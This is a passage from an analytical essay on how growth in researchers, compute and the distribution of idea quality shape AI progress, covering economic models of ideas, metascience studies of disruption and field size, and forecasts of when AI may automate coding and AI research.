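The selection effect is stronger when employers and universities are better at recognising ability. If they could rank every candidate perfectly and always took the best first, growth would never bring in a researcher better than the field's existing best, whereas if they chose at random, newcomers would be as good on average as everyone else. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers agreed about proposals at close to the rate expected by chance, so selection for taste may be weak. But admissions committees also see grades and past work, which are some evidence of other abilities.

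A field may also have shut out able people for reasons unrelated to their ability. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Participants who did well were especially likely to advance knowledge later. But participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich countries, which implies that their average publication received about a third fewer citations.

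Growth that brings in such people could raise the average. If 1,000 newcomers averaged half a standard deviation above the existing researchers, they would include nearly five people at the old one-in-1,000 level, about three times as many as the 9,000 weaker newcomers. The Olympiad evidence casts doubt on the assumption that people outside a field always have less to offer, but it does not establish that AI has a group of such strong potential researchers to draw on. Contest problems take hours and have known answers, so success at them is a limited guide to research taste, and some of the missing mathematicians may already work in technology.

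### Draws of people and draws of ideas

A field can find a better idea without gaining a better researcher. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have ten ideas a year. They will have tried 10,000 ideas after one year and 100,000 after ten, but if nobody has joined, their best researcher is still the best of 1,000.

The difference matters when AI systems supply the labor. A lab that runs 1,000 copies of the same model gets 1,000 researchers with the same taste, so the best is no better than the average. The copies may still try different ideas, but if they share blind spots, the lab would get far fewer than 1,000 independent draws.

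Economists related population to ideas in this way long before anyone applied it to AI. The simplest version counts inventions without considering which is best. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them, because a new technique costs the same to invent however many people use it. In this simple model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

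For most of history, better technology mainly allowed the world to feed more people, so Kremer expected the growth rate of population to be proportional to its size too. His figures start with about 125,000 people a million years BC, when population grew by 0.0003% a year. In 1960 there were about 3 billion people, and the rate was 2.0%. Population had grown about 24,000-fold and its growth rate nearly 7,000-fold, which is a fairly good match over such a range, although the early numbers are very uncertain. Growth rates have since fallen, which Kremer explains by families having fewer children as incomes rise. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change.

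Kremer's simple model corresponds to an idea production function with β equal to zero. He also considered a more general equation that Jones had proposed, in which steady technological progress requires a growing population. Kremer found that the general equation fitted both early and modern history.

More people can also make each person less productive. Kremer pointed to low research output in populous, poor countries, where crowding may have kept incomes down. If land accounts for a third of production, doubling the population with the same technology reduces income per person by about 21%. If each person's chance of inventing something is proportional to income, total invention still rises, but by 59% instead of 100%. Kremer calculated that total invention would fall only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The equivalent for an AI lab is hiring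 researchers without buying more chips.

### When only the best idea counts

Kremer's model gives every invention the same weight. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Samuel Kortum, 1997) models research as a search in which each new technique has a random quality and producers use the best one found so far. In this model, most new ideas add nothing because they are worse than a technique already in use.

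In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum sought to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly flat while the number of research scientists and engineers in American industry had grown dramatically over three decades and productivity had kept rising. In his model, the range of undiscovered techniques does not change, so the best technique becomes harder to beat as it improves, and research effort must grow just to keep the number of patents constant.

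The mathematics is the same as for the best researcher. Let K be the number of ideas tried so far, and let the share of ideas better than x be x^(−b), a Pareto curve with exponent b. The best idea is typically around the level that one idea in K exceeds, so

K × x^(−b) = 1, which gives x = K^(1/b).

With b = 2, if a field tries 1,000 ideas a year, its best idea has a value of about 32 after one year, 100 after ten years and 316 after 100 years. The second 3.2-fold improvement takes ten times as long as the first. If the total number of ideas tried grows by 10% a year instead, the value of the best idea grows by about 4.9% a year for as long as that growth continues.

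If R is the number of new ideas tried each year and the best idea found so far sets S, the typical path of Kortum's model follows the equation in Kwa's model, S′ = S^(1−β) × R (apart from a constant), with β equal to the Pareto exponent b. Ideas get harder to find because each new best idea is harder to beat, and this happens more slowly when the tail is heavier.

Kortum's model describes a choice between rival designs for the same component better than it describes software efficiency as a whole. If it applied literally to software efficiency, Kwa's β of 0.3 to 1 would mean that tenfold more ideas multiply the best one by between 10 and about 2,000, and the Pareto curve would be so heavy-tailed that its average was infinite. Single ideas seem unlikely to vary that much. A likelier explanation for Kwa's β is that AI developers combine methods, such as a better model design and better data,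 and the gains partly multiply.

### How combinations can make up for a thin tail

In Kortum's model, steady exponential progress from a steadily growing research effort requires a Pareto tail. Jones asked whether progress could continue without one. If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail instead, the quality of the best idea grows only with the logarithm of the number tried. A field that has tried 1,000 ideas would have to try a million to double the quality of its best idea, and a trillion to double it again. Ordinary growth in the number of researchers can't sustain that for long.

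Jones answers that new ideas often combine old ones. He treats an idea as a recipe that includes or omits each available ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, 20 make over a million and 40 make over a trillion. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles the quality of the best recipe, even though the distribution of quality has a thin tail.

This doesn't work for every distribution. Suppose the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year:

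| Tail of the quality distribution | What happens to the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Gompertz, thinner than exponential | It improves by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth fades |
| Normal | It grows by a steady percentage, half as fast as the ingredients |
| Exponential | It grows by a steady percentage, as fast as the ingredients |
| Lognormal or Pareto | Its growth keeps accelerating |

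The lognormal row is surprising because the lognormal looked almost the same as the exponential in the table of researchers. Combinations reach so far into the tail that a small difference between the distributions greatly changes the result.

Field size still matters in Jones's model because researchers have to find the ingredients and test the recipes. His equation for the number of ingredients includes the usual penalties for working in parallel and for ideas getting harder to find, so steady growth in ingredients requires a growing number of researchers. Combinations change how much the field gains from that growth.

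Nobody can test so many recipes. Twenty optional changes to a training method can be combined in over a million ways, and a lab would not have enough chips for a separate training run of each. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are probably like chicken ice cream. Researchers can reject those without testing them. How far this works in AI depends on how well researchers can predict which changes will help, so research taste may matter more as the number of possible combinations grows.

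The million versions are also not independent of each other. Two training methods that differ in one minor setting will usually perform about equally well, so trying both adds little. Jones expects his result to hold if this similarity fades quickly as recipes become more different, but he leaves that case to later work.

Jones offers a test based on patent counts. Under a Pareto tail, a new best idea is typically a large percentage improvement on the last, so a constant number of record-setting ideas each year is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, each record beats the last by a smaller percentage, so steady growth requires more and more of them. Kortum had noted that American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019, however, they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones concludes that the evidence favors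 thin tails and combinations.

That rise may partly reflect changes in patent law that made patents easier to get. Jones therefore also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose more than 20-fold over about a century, but it hardly changed between 1950 and 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Neither model predicts such an uneven path. The data are evidence against a constant flow of important ideas, but they provide little evidence about the tail of the distribution for AI methods.

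### The 2008 exchange about population and time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about what would happen to progress if researchers ran on computers that kept getting faster. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Underconstrained Abstractions* (2008), Hanson said that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought.

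Yudkowsky objected that 100 times as many people do not achieve what the same people would in 100 times as many years. He argued that science advances in generations, each of which picks out the best ideas and builds on them, so more time allows more generations. He thought a larger population would instead scale "more like the right end of the curve" that produces each generation's best ideas. He added that someone with 100 times the computing speed could choose between faster researchers and more of them, and so would benefit at least as much as from a 100-fold speed-up. Hanson replied that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers differently from other kinds of labor, but he did not address the point about the best ideas.

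The curves above make it possible to put rough numbers on Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the values in the table of researchers are instead the factors by which ideas multiply software efficiency, and each generation adopts only its best idea. Ten generations that each try 1,000 ideas would multiply efficiency by 3.7 ten times over, or about 480,000-fold. One generation that tries all 10,000 ideas would multiply it by 4.8 under the lognormal, or by 11.7 under the curve with the heaviest tail. The same number of ideas achieves vastly more when later researchers can build on earlier results. (The gap would be smaller if ideas got harder to find from one generation to the next.)

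The benefit of a larger population is more sensitive to the tail of the distribution, which Yudkowsky did not specify, suggesting in the essay only that the quality of ideas might follow "some kind of Gaussian or power-law" distribution. In this example, ten times as many people would make software efficiency double about 1.2 times as often under the lognormal and 1.9 times as often under the heaviest tail. These speed-ups correspond to a λ, the exponent for parallel work, of about 0.08 and 0.27.

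Both are below the 0.4 to 0.6 that forecasting models commonly use. Those higher values are easier to justify if a field adopts many good ideas at once, as it can when one team improves the training data while another works on the model's design. A larger field then gains from its tenth-best idea as well as its best, provided that somebody notices it. That may be harder in a large field where attention concentrates on well-known work.

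## Whether larger fields produce more breakthroughs in practice

The calculations for the best researcher and the best idea assume that people's attempts are independent and that somebody notices a good result. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of making a particular breakthrough. If they all try different things, the field is almost certain to make it. If they instead split into 100 groups, and everyone within a group tries the same thing, the field makes only 100 separate attempts and has a 9.5% chance. Doubling the size of every group wouldn't raise that chance.

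Attention similarly affects whether a larger field produces more breakthroughs. If a field grows tenfold but each good idea becomes ten times less likely to catch on, the number of breakthroughs that people use stays the same.

### How independent are researchers' attempts?

Researchers mostly stay close to earlier work. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, modelled which topics appear together in about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Using only data from earlier years, their model distinguished the combinations that researchers later published from random ones at least about 95% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds, because most random combinations make no sense and even very original researchers would avoid them.

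Biomedical papers that drew on the least expected combinations of journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be among the most-cited tenth of their year. Papers whose authors addressed an audience far from their own background were 3.5 times as likely. These figures probably overstate the success rate of unusual projects, since many failures never become papers. But they suggest that 1,000 newcomers from other fields may add more independent attempts than 1,000 people with the same training as the existing researchers.

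### Do large fields notice new ideas?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that too many papers can keep a field from noticing its best new ideas, for two reasons. First, readers with more papers than they can absorb use famous ones to make sense of the rest, so authors tie their work to those. Second, new ideas spread gradually from reader to reader, and when many arrive at once, they interfere with one another. They compare this to a sandpile. If the grains fall slowly, one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, they cause many small slides that disrupt each other.

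Chu and Evans tested the argument on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, measuring a field's size by the number of papers published in a year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field had 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it had 100,000. The share of citations going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

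The ranking of the most-cited papers also became more stable as fields grew. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, the ranks of its 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with their ranks a year later. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. Few new papers reached the top in large fields, but those that did usually got there in less than a year, compared with about nine years in small fields. Chu and Evans take this speed as a sign that ideas no longer gain a following gradually.

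They also used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing its references. The last row of the table follows from their percentages.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an index above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of papers in that top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

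As a field grows, the share of highly disruptive papers falls steeply, but their number still rises. When the total number of papers increases a hundredfold, the number of highly disruptive ones increases about sevenfold, which would correspond to a λ (the exponent for parallel work) of about 0.4. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers, it increases only 1.7-fold, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.2. The comparison is loose because λ relates researchers to progress, not papers to citation patterns, but on these figures larger fields produce more breakthroughs, with strongly diminishing returns.

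Large fields also tend to be old, so age could explain some of the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjust for the year and for differences among subjects. After these adjustments, tenfold growth raises the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so the effect of size alone seems much smaller. Chu and Evans also can't rule out that a field grows because it has already settled on a fruitful set of ideas.

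By contrast, an earlier study, *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), found that citations had become more evenly spread in medicine, the social sciences, and the natural sciences and engineering. Both results could be right. If a discipline splits into more subjects, each with its own famous papers, citations can spread out across the discipline while becoming more concentrated within each subject.

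A 2021 blog post about the research, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, accepts the argument but makes an exception for breakthroughs that individual researchers or small labs can check fairly easily, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Many AI methods fit this exception, since anyone with a few chips can train a small model and compare the scores. The exception doesn't cover methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs.

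### Computer science since the transformer

AI has grown so fast that it should show these problems if any field does. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year. The coefficient is 0 if all these keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. It stayed flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

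Attention clearly became more concentrated, at least in the words that authors used, but papers that share a term can address very different research questions. For example, one paper may use a language model to summarise medical records while another uses it to design chips.

Lu and colleagues also assigned each of 3.7 million authors to AI, systems or theory every year, according to where they published most. They found 918,862 changes of subfield over 36 years, 53.8% of them into AI. This total includes moves back and forth, so a researcher who alternates between AI and systems adds a switch each time, half of them into AI. If arrivals and departures had balanced, AI could have received at most 50% of all switches, so the 53.8% implies at least about 70,000 more switches into AI than out of it, a real but modest shift for a group of that size.

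Researchers were most likely to move into AI 31.8 years after their first publication, although Lu and colleagues call these people mid-career. Such moves take experienced people away from other subjects, but they may also bring unfamiliar ideas into AI. Shi and Evans's results suggest that successful papers often come about this way.

Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025. The data include 73,089 reviews, but only ICLR supplied them for the whole period. Most of the other conferences supplied them only for 2023 or 2024, so a change in the mix of conferences could explain part of the fall. Lower confidence also doesn't show that decisions got worse, though Lu and colleagues write that acceptance "increasingly resembles a coin flip".

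Their most striking claim is about exhaustion. They treat each noun as an idea and count it as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it in that year and at least ten in the next. An idea dies after three years without being stable. The number of active ideas grew along an S-shaped curve after each breakthrough and then dropped below it. They model the drop as

active ideas = L(t) × e^(−r × (t − d))

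L(t) is the S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, d is the year the decline begins, and r is the rate of decline. If r is 0.05, for example, the number of active ideas is 14% below the curve three years into the decline. The ceiling rose with each breakthrough. The drop in active ideas was modest after AlexNet in 2012 but severe after the transformer. Another drop seems to have begun after large language models arrived, though Lu and colleagues say the data since 2022 are "too thin for a definitive claim".

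The evidence for a steeper drop each time is weak. The model has six adjustable parameters and only about six yearly figures to fit in the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, and a curve that flexible can match almost any short series. The same pattern appears in structural biology, where new ideas rose and fell after cryo-electron microscopy became a standard way to image proteins, and again, less strongly, after the protein-prediction system AlphaFold. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to computer science, but it adds only two more cycles.

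Lu and colleagues infer, but did not directly observe, that a dominant method uses up the variety of ideas its successor would have come from. Nobody can count the breakthroughs that failed to happen, and fewer active nouns might mean that researchers had dropped ideas that didn't work.

Lu and colleagues also simulated "reciprocal review", a rule at several conferences under which people who submit more papers have to review more. In the simulation, five prolific scientists out of 100 took over much of the reviewing, and accepted papers clustered around their tastes. This isn't surprising, because the simulated reviewers give a paper's closeness to their own taste 7.5 times as much weight as its quality. Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of what could happen rather than a prediction.

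A defender of the field could reply that converging on one approach is efficient. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought scientists normally spend most of their time working out the consequences of a shared approach. If transformers keep improving, a researcher may achieve more by working on them than by searching for a replacement. Software efficiency also rose quickly while researchers' attention narrowed.

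Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient for the current approach, but worry about how much it leaves for the next one. If λ is 0.4, moving 5% of researchers to unfashionable ideas would slow progress on the main approach by only about 2%, because those who remain would get in each other's way less. That slowdown would be worth accepting if even a few of the unfashionable ideas turned out to matter.

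### Small teams and large teams

The effect of growth may also depend on whether newcomers form new teams or join existing ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Papers' disruption fell by 70% as team size rose from one to 50. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

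The pattern did not hold in computing and some kinds of engineering. The data covered journals, but researchers in these fields publish much of their best work at conferences, so the study provides little evidence about AI either way.

Huang and Xie (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, using data on 47 million papers. They argue that the earlier result mostly comes from how the disruption index, D = (i − j) / (i + j + k), treats long lists of references. In the earlier example, 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references (i), 10 cite both (j) and 30 cite only the references (k), so D is 0.5. Suppose the paper had also cited a textbook that 20 of those 60 papers cite, as do 400 other papers that cite neither the paper nor its other references. Then i is 40, j is 30 and k is 430, so D falls to 0.02 even though the discovery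 is the same.

Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their disruption scores. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, and disruption scores then rose with team size. They also designed an index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. This index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

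In tests, the new index ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. The standard index did so 73% of the time for Nobel Prize papers, 55% for computer science papers that had won "test of time" awards, and only 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Chance would give 50%.

This is a serious problem for the standard index, but the new one may partly measure how often a paper is cited. Suppose a paper has ten references, each cited by 100 other papers, and 1,000 later papers cite the paper itself. Each of those 1,000 also cites one of the ten references, and they are split evenly among the ten. The standard index gives D = −0.5, which classes the paper as only developing earlier work. The new index compares the paper with each reference separately. In each comparison, 900 papers cite only the paper, 100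 cite both and 100 cite only the reference, so the score is 0.73. If only 20 later papers had cited it in the same pattern, the score would be 0.13. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams get many citations, so both could score well on the new index without having replaced any earlier work.

Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since large teams may also have more money or choose different problems. The dispute therefore gives a forecaster little reason to think that growing teams in AI make a breakthrough more or less likely.

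### Has science become less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk also used the disruption index in a well-known 2023 *Nature* study of science as a whole. They reported that papers became less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, and patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of scientists grew greatly over these decades, so the result could mean that larger fields are less inventive.

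*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and D equals 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. As databases improved, fewer papers would have received a false score of 1, so the average would have fallen even if science had not changed. Because of a software bug, one of the original charts left out 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, though the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. For patents, it became smaller. They also checked 100 papers and patents that supposedly had no references, and 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have some.

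Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when papers with no references are excluded. In the critics' database, average disruption still falls by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues also found that this database contained millions of editorials, obituaries and other items that aren't research. Of the papers Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in the original study's database, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

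The reply is fairly convincing about missing references. It is less convincing about the problem Huang and Xie describe, which is that reference lists have grown longer over time, and longer lists lower the index even when no records are missing. Park and colleagues adjusted for the number of references in their regressions, but the index falls steeply over the first 30 or so references and then levels off, so a straight-line adjustment can't remove the whole effect.

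Evidence that doesn't rely on citations is therefore more useful. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk also helped write, is an inventory of 105 studies. Most report a decline, including some that used the text of patents or the rate at which new companies displace old ones. Many of the other studies apply versions of the same index to the same few databases, so the inventory contains fewer than 105 independent results. One study that didn't report a decline covered 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found no clear trend after adjusting for changes in citation habits.

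The results for AI are mixed. According to the inventory, a study of 646,100 AI papers found that disruption fell until 2014 and then rose as deep learning took over. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found that disruption declined over the last two decades in nearly every category. Both findings may be correct, since patents often protect applications of methods that researchers have already published.

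Even if average disruptiveness has really declined, the number of breakthroughs need not have fallen. Park, Leahey and Funk found in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant while the total grew. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of breakthroughs when research effort grows, with technology still improving at a steady rate. The constant number is further evidence that ideas get harder to find, though crowding or a loss of variety could also produce it.

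### More people and fewer directions

AI researchers could therefore explore fewer directions even as exceptional people join the field. If the best people all chose to improve the same kind of model, that kind of model would improve faster, but the field would be no more likely to find a different one.

It isn't clear that growth has reduced the number of people working outside a field's main approach. If a field grows from 10,000 to 100,000 people and the share working outside the main approach falls from 30% to 10%, attention becomes more concentrated, but the number of people trying something else rises from 3,000 to 10,000. That number would fall only if the share dropped below 3%. A Gini coefficient for keywords can't show whether the number has risen or fallen, and publications miss most of the work inside the leading companies.

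Limited access to compute may narrow the range of ideas tested more than researchers' interests do. Four companies that each test 50 ideas at large scale in a year can try 200 different ideas, but if they all follow the same published results, they may try little more than 50. Hiring more researchers would give them more proposals to choose from without changing how many they can test. Ideas that need only a few chips have a better chance of being tested, because people outside those companies can try them too.

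## How far these inputs move forecast dates

Forecasters can test how much hiring or chip purchases matter by changing one of them in a model and recalculating the date. Slower growth in compute can delay AI milestones by years. Slower hiring seems to delay them much less, mainly because current models assume that AI systems will soon do most of the research labor.

### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

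In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind its scenario *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median, the expected arrival of a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. A superhuman coder is an AI system that does as much coding as a leading company would get if all its human coders were as good as its best one, each had 30 copies and every copy worked 30 times as fast. The project divided the five-year shift roughly as follows:

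| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI systems before they reach the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for how fast coding ability grows | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human labor | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as a research input | 1 year |

The project did not separate labor from compute in the one year of delay it attributes to slower growth, so hiring may account for only a small part of that year. Part of the two-year change also comes from how the model turns inputs into progress. In the old model, AI systems that doubled the speed of software research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The new model allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the same help from AI brings the milestone forward by less.

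The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again gives earlier dates for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They relied mostly on METR's time horizon, and none of their main reasons involved hiring or chip purchases. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Because new models had kept the time horizon on a fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

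This method depends heavily on one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In his note for METR, Kwa pointed out that the automated coder could arrive in 2028 or 2049 depending on its value. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, or how many times as fast programmers work with AI. All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than before.

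In the simplest version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast date is spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be late 2027. A forecaster can do this calculation without knowing the number of researchers, but has to assume that whatever hiring contributed to the past trend will continue.

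The full model includes human labor and compute, but the project had not updated its projections of either since December. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure than he had in December. All the August dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no slowdown from regulation or voluntary pauses.

Slower growth in the inputs affects late dates more than early ones. In Halstead's version of the model, the chance of an automated coder is 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% five years later. Compute and human labor grow more slowly in those later years, so each further step towards the milestone takes longer. The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence for longer timelines might therefore make the project less confident about the date, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

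### Why the labor share hardly matters in Kwa's model

Kwa's simpler model for METR estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. His note gives the median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. When he varied each parameter in turn, two moved the date far more than the rest. One is β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the other is how much effective compute must grow to automate more of the work.

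The speed of automation matters so much because its plausible range is very wide. The automated share of research follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute at one end of Kwa's range and 67 times as much at the other. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 and 240 million times as much, respectively. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year in the model (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from compute). At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years in the fast case and 7.5 years in the slow one.

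Setting β to 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, has a smaller but still noticeable effect, moving the median to 2034.

The date doesn't depend heavily on the labor share, the weight of labor relative to compute in producing research, because both inputs grow quickly. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its staff, its compute grows 2.6-fold, and AI goes from doing half of all research tasks to three-quarters. The staff can then put four times as much labor into each remaining task. Research output rises 2.5-fold at the lowest labor share in Kwa's range and 2.7-fold at the highest. Kwa also sets software growth at the start of 2026 to 5-fold a year, so changing the labor share doesn't change the initial speed.

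This result doesn't mean that either input could stop growing with little effect. With every parameter at the middle of its range, Kwa's equations give 99% automation in late 2032. If human labor grew by 10% a year from the start of 2026, rather than doubling every year until 2029, the date would be about five months later. If compute instead grew at half its assumed rate throughout (1.6-fold a year until 2029, rather than 2.6-fold), the date would be around 2040. These calculations are rough, but rounding can't explain the difference between a delay of five months and one of seven years.

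Hiring has so little effect here because automation soon adds far more labor. At 99% automation, the same staff can put 100 times as much labor into each remaining task as without automation. A company that doubled its staff every year would need almost seven years to gain as much. Compute has a larger weight than labor in research and is also used directly in training, so slower compute growth means fewer experiments and less capable models. The five-month delay would be longer if labor's true weight were larger than the one Kwa uses.

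AI labor also changes how much compute each researcher has. In Kwa's simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, compute per coder (human or AI) is much lower by then than it is today. In those that reach it around 2035, compute per coder is about the same as today.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied slower compute growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. In their model, a company's time horizon depends on effective compute, and experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Once growth is steady, this leads to

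growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The 1 in brackets is the direct effect of training with more compute, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

The researchers tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. The researchers estimated e at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single value fitted both families well, though the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

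They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model gave these delays relative to a continued trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month time horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month time horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

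Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on time, but one ten doublings away arrives almost three years late. The delays are much longer if the gains from training compute level off. In an alternative version of the model that allows for this, the one-week milestone arrives seven years late instead of two.

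The dates in the table are already outdated because they extrapolate from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo now uses, AI systems would reach more of these milestones before the slowdown began, so the delays should be shorter too.

The most disputable part of the model is its assumption that labor makes no difference. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker adopted it partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. In an appendix, they give human labor about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

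Labor can have the larger weight in research and still change the result little, because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and compute also contributes directly through training. If halving compute growth removes 45% of the growth in time horizon, compute accounts for about 90% of that growth and hiring for 10%, so OpenAI's progress on this measure would have been only about a tenth slower with no increase in staff. However, the appendix counts only people as labor. If AI systems do much of the research, labor can keep growing after hiring stops, and better algorithms let the same chips do more of this work.

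### What researchers thought half the inputs would have cost

Before coding agents were in wide use, survey respondents gave labor and compute more equal importance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

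Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But they considered all five inputs important, and their answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

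Suspiciously many respondents said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, so some probably misunderstood the question. The question about computing costs is also ambiguous. If the cost fell by 90%, half that fall could mean a 45% drop, which leaves the cost at 55% of its original level. It could also mean half as many halvings, which leaves the cost at about a third of its original level. People who read it the first way were imagining a much bigger loss of compute.

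An earlier survey suggests that experts once expected compute to speed up AI research less than current models predict. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), only 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. In Kwa's model, with middle values for the exponents, 2.8 times the compute is enough to double research output. The participants may have doubted that people could make use of unlimited compute, which was a more reasonable worry in 2019 than it is now.

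### AI agents as research labor

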